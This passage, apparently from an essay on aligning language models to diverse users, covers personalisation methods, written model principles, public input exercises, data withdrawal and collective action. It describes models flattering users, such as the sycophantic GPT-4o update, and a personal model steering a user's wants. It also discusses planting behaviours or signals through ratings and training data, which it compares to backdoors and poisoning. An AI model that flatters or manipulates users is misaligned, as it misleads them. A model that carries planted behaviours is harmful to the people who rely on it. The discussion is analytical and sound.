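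On PRISM, none of the five older personalised methods that Cai and colleagues tried beat the pooled model overall. Personalisation also did little for the worst-served tenth of users, whom it is supposed to help most. One version of Cai and colleagues' own method predicted only about 38% of these users' choices correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Chance explains part of this low figure, because each person had only about three test conversations. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, XRec, the parameters fitted to each user had almost no effect. Giving each user someone else's parameters changed the quality score of the chosen text by at most 0.0008.

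Predicting a choice is also easier than writing a response that someone finds more useful. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models infer facts about 50 users from 550 real conversations, choose the relevant facts and write personalised responses. Human judges found the personalised response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, though language models acting as judges gave inflated scores. The models often generalised too far. For example, a model might conclude from one translation request that the user was learning French. A small checking model trained on human judgements can catch many of these errors. In a trial on 250 inferred facts, sending the doubtful ones back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

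Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of writing and classification tasks. The results with real users are a reason to expect smaller gains from personalising a general chatbot, at least until people contribute more data or the methods improve.

### What personal models leave unsolved

Personalisation stops one user affecting others only if what the system learns from her changes only her own part of the system. In Cai and colleagues' method, training on users' comparisons changes the shared base rewards as well as each user's own weights. The method also counts users more heavily if it predicts their choices badly. With the published settings, it multiplies a user's loss by 0.88 if that loss is one unit above the cut-off and by 0.12 if it is one unit below. This is meant to help people with unusual preferences, but somebody who rates at random or wants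 to plant a behaviour may also be hard to predict. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could exploit this.

The operator could freeze the base after training, so that new users change only their own weights. But *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points out that the base has to be learned from users diverse enough to reveal the differences that matter. If no lorry drivers took part in training, there may be no base reward that reflects the height of bridges, and no choice of personal weights can make up for that. Personal models therefore still need pooled data that includes minority users.

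A personal model may also flatter its user more than a shared one would. If it is rewarded for her approval, it learns to do whatever she approves of, and no other users' ratings counteract this. In the GPT-4o episode, users' liking for agreement helped make a shared model too flattering, and a personal model could learn which kind of agreement its own user likes. Gârbacea adds that a personal model could gradually change what its user wants into something more profitable for the company.

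Gârbacea replies that a shared model influences people too, by making them more alike. She cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after heavy use of language models. This is a fair argument against treating a shared model as neutral, but it doesn't help the gambler. Gârbacea's other suggestions are more useful in that case, especially letting users see and correct what a system has inferred and having testers try to provoke harmful adaptations.

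Fitting a model to each user can't settle how to treat people who don't use the system. Suppose 500 drivers can each save two minutes by cutting through a quiet residential street. Each driver's model recommends the street, and the drivers are pleased, but the residents get the traffic. Pooling the drivers' ratings gives the same result because the residents aren't rating routes, so somebody has to represent them in another way.

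### Personalisation within common limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). National and international law would set the outer limits on a model's behaviour, the company's rules would set narrower ones, and users could adapt the model within those limits. This would let people choose the tone and detail they want without letting anyone remove protections for others.

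Gârbacea also accepts limits and suggests where to put them:

| What the model could adapt | Examples | Her recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly affects the user | Tone, length, format, technical level | Let users decide |
| Could reinforce something harmful | Contested values, emotional subjects, vulnerable users | Adapt only with safeguards and user control |
| Affects others or involves facts | Accuracy, safety information, harm to third parties | Keep the same for everybody |

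Under this scheme, a dislike of tunnels is personal, a bridge closure applies to everyone, and the common rules cover the residents' street. The boundaries are less clear in other cases. Users may decide the tone, yet the flattering version of GPT-4o did harm partly through its tone. Accuracy has to be the same for everyone, but the date of Malaysia's independence has two reasonable answers.

The limits also have to be enforced. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not enforce common safety rules, and suggest adding a shared safety model to filter each personal model's responses. This filter might stop a personal model from encouraging a user to gamble, even if she would reward it for doing so. Gârbacea wants the limits to be set through an open process that people can challenge, much as legal systems make binding rules for people with different values.

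### Written principles that override feedback

Companies already write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document gives staff a common framework for training and testing, and gives everyone else a text to read and criticise. Pooled ratings don't offer this, since nobody can look through a million thumbs-ups and see in advance that they will produce a model that flatters users. Written principles can also protect people who never rate anything, including the residents of the quiet street, and the principles can stay the same even when most users reward the model for breaking them.

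A model may not follow a written rule. The February 2025 Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update two months later. Rules also need interpreting. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which people could apply in many ways. Halpern and colleagues note that a list of principles is itself a product of combining people's views, and someone still has to use judgement when the principles conflict.

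The usual objection to written principles is that a company that writes them alone has more power over its model than any user had in the experiments described earlier, and most of the people affected have no say. This is why some supporters of written principles want the public to help write them.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", Anthropic's name for the principles it trains Claude to follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers favoured statements that had support across opinion groups, removed duplicates and turned the rest into principles.

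About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and maths, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. This work had little direct effect on Claude, though Anthropic later added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

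OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions initial pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. Its participants, about 1,000 people in 19 countries and roughly a third of them in the United States, didn't read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

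The participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' views and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher, but not the automated process, noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

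OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, put off others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The more fundamental a rule was, the less likely OpenAI was to change it. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the Model Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, which does little for minority users. It accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several.

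The two exercises combined people's views differently. Participants in Anthropic's exercise proposed principles and saw one another's statements, while OpenAI's participants judged examples separately and left the company to infer the principles. Neither exercise gave the public the final decision. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that even a good public discussion of a model's rules does little to change the balance of power. They want companies to discuss with the public what the models are for, a bigger question than how the models should respond.

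### What can individual users ask for?

A user who lets a company train on her conversations has agreed to one use of her data, but she may not have thought about whether she wants to shape the answers that strangers receive. The hospital worker who said that "last year" meant the past 12 months was giving instructions for her own task and had no reason to expect them to change a colleague's figures. An operator could ask about private and shared uses separately, so that users could keep a private memory without adding to a shared one. The people who receive the answers also have a claim to be considered. An answer drawn from a shared memory could come with a note that it rests on one unconfirmed report, but a model's weights don't provide this information.

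Users can also reasonably ask to be told when the model's behaviour changes, particularly if they rely on it for work. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. Announcing every update is practical for occasional releases but not for a company like Cursor, which can release several versions in a day. Such a company could instead publish a notice whenever a tested behaviour, such as how often the model asks questions before editing code, changes by more than a stated amount.

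Withdrawing past contributions is harder. Gârbacea wants users to be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about their preferences. In a system like Cai and colleagues', the personal part is easy to delete because it is only two weights per user, but what the user added to the shared base remains. The sure way to remove that is to retrain the base without their data, which an opt-out covering only new conversations doesn't require.

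Withdrawal can also harm other people. If the lorry driver in the quarry example withdraws her ratings and the operator retrains, the model goes back to recommending the two roads equally often, which is worse for other lorry drivers who need the north road. Her claim to have the ratings removed is strong if they reveal something about her, but weaker if others have come to rely on them for safety. In that case, the operator could check the facts independently and keep them after deleting her ratings.

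### When does organising become poisoning?

Users have more power when they act together. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) describe data strikes, in which people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company, and a gentler tactic in which they give data to a competitor instead. If 1,000 typical users out of a million stop rating, the company will hardly notice. It would matter much more if the only people who know which bridges are too low for lorries went on strike, though this might harm lorry drivers first.

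Groups can also coordinate what they contribute. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) simulated a group of freelancers who edited their CVs according to a shared plan, knowing that a model would use the CVs to learn to identify skills. They found that a very small fraction of the data could be enough to control how the model treated the signal the group had planted. Technically this is close to a backdoor, but the aim could be to win better treatment for the freelancers.

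Some cases are easy to classify, such as when a group of lorry drivers wants the operator of a route service to account for low bridges.

| What the drivers do | Is it poisoning? |
|---|---|
| Encourage one another to rate more routes, honestly | No, even if it changes the model |
| Stop rating until the operator adds bridge heights | No, because they plant nothing |
| Openly give every route a thumbs down until the operator negotiates | Disputed |
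| Report a false closure to keep cars off a road they use | Yes |

Honest contributions from real people are legitimate even when the people have organised, much as a campaign that gets its supporters to vote isn't election fraud. False reports that send other users the wrong way are poisoning, whatever cause they serve. The protest ratings are harder to judge because they are insincere and make the service worse for people outside the dispute, but the drivers aren't hiding what they are doing and may have no other way to get the company's attention. *Data Leverage* lists deliberate poisoning as a tactic the public could use, while a security engineer would probably treat these ratings as an attack.

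An operator who sees only the ratings still can't tell honest drivers from fake accounts. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage quick ratings from individuals and discourage users from discussing problems or giving feedback as a group. A group with a reasonable complaint then has to submit many similar ratings from separate accounts, which looks like a coordinated attack.
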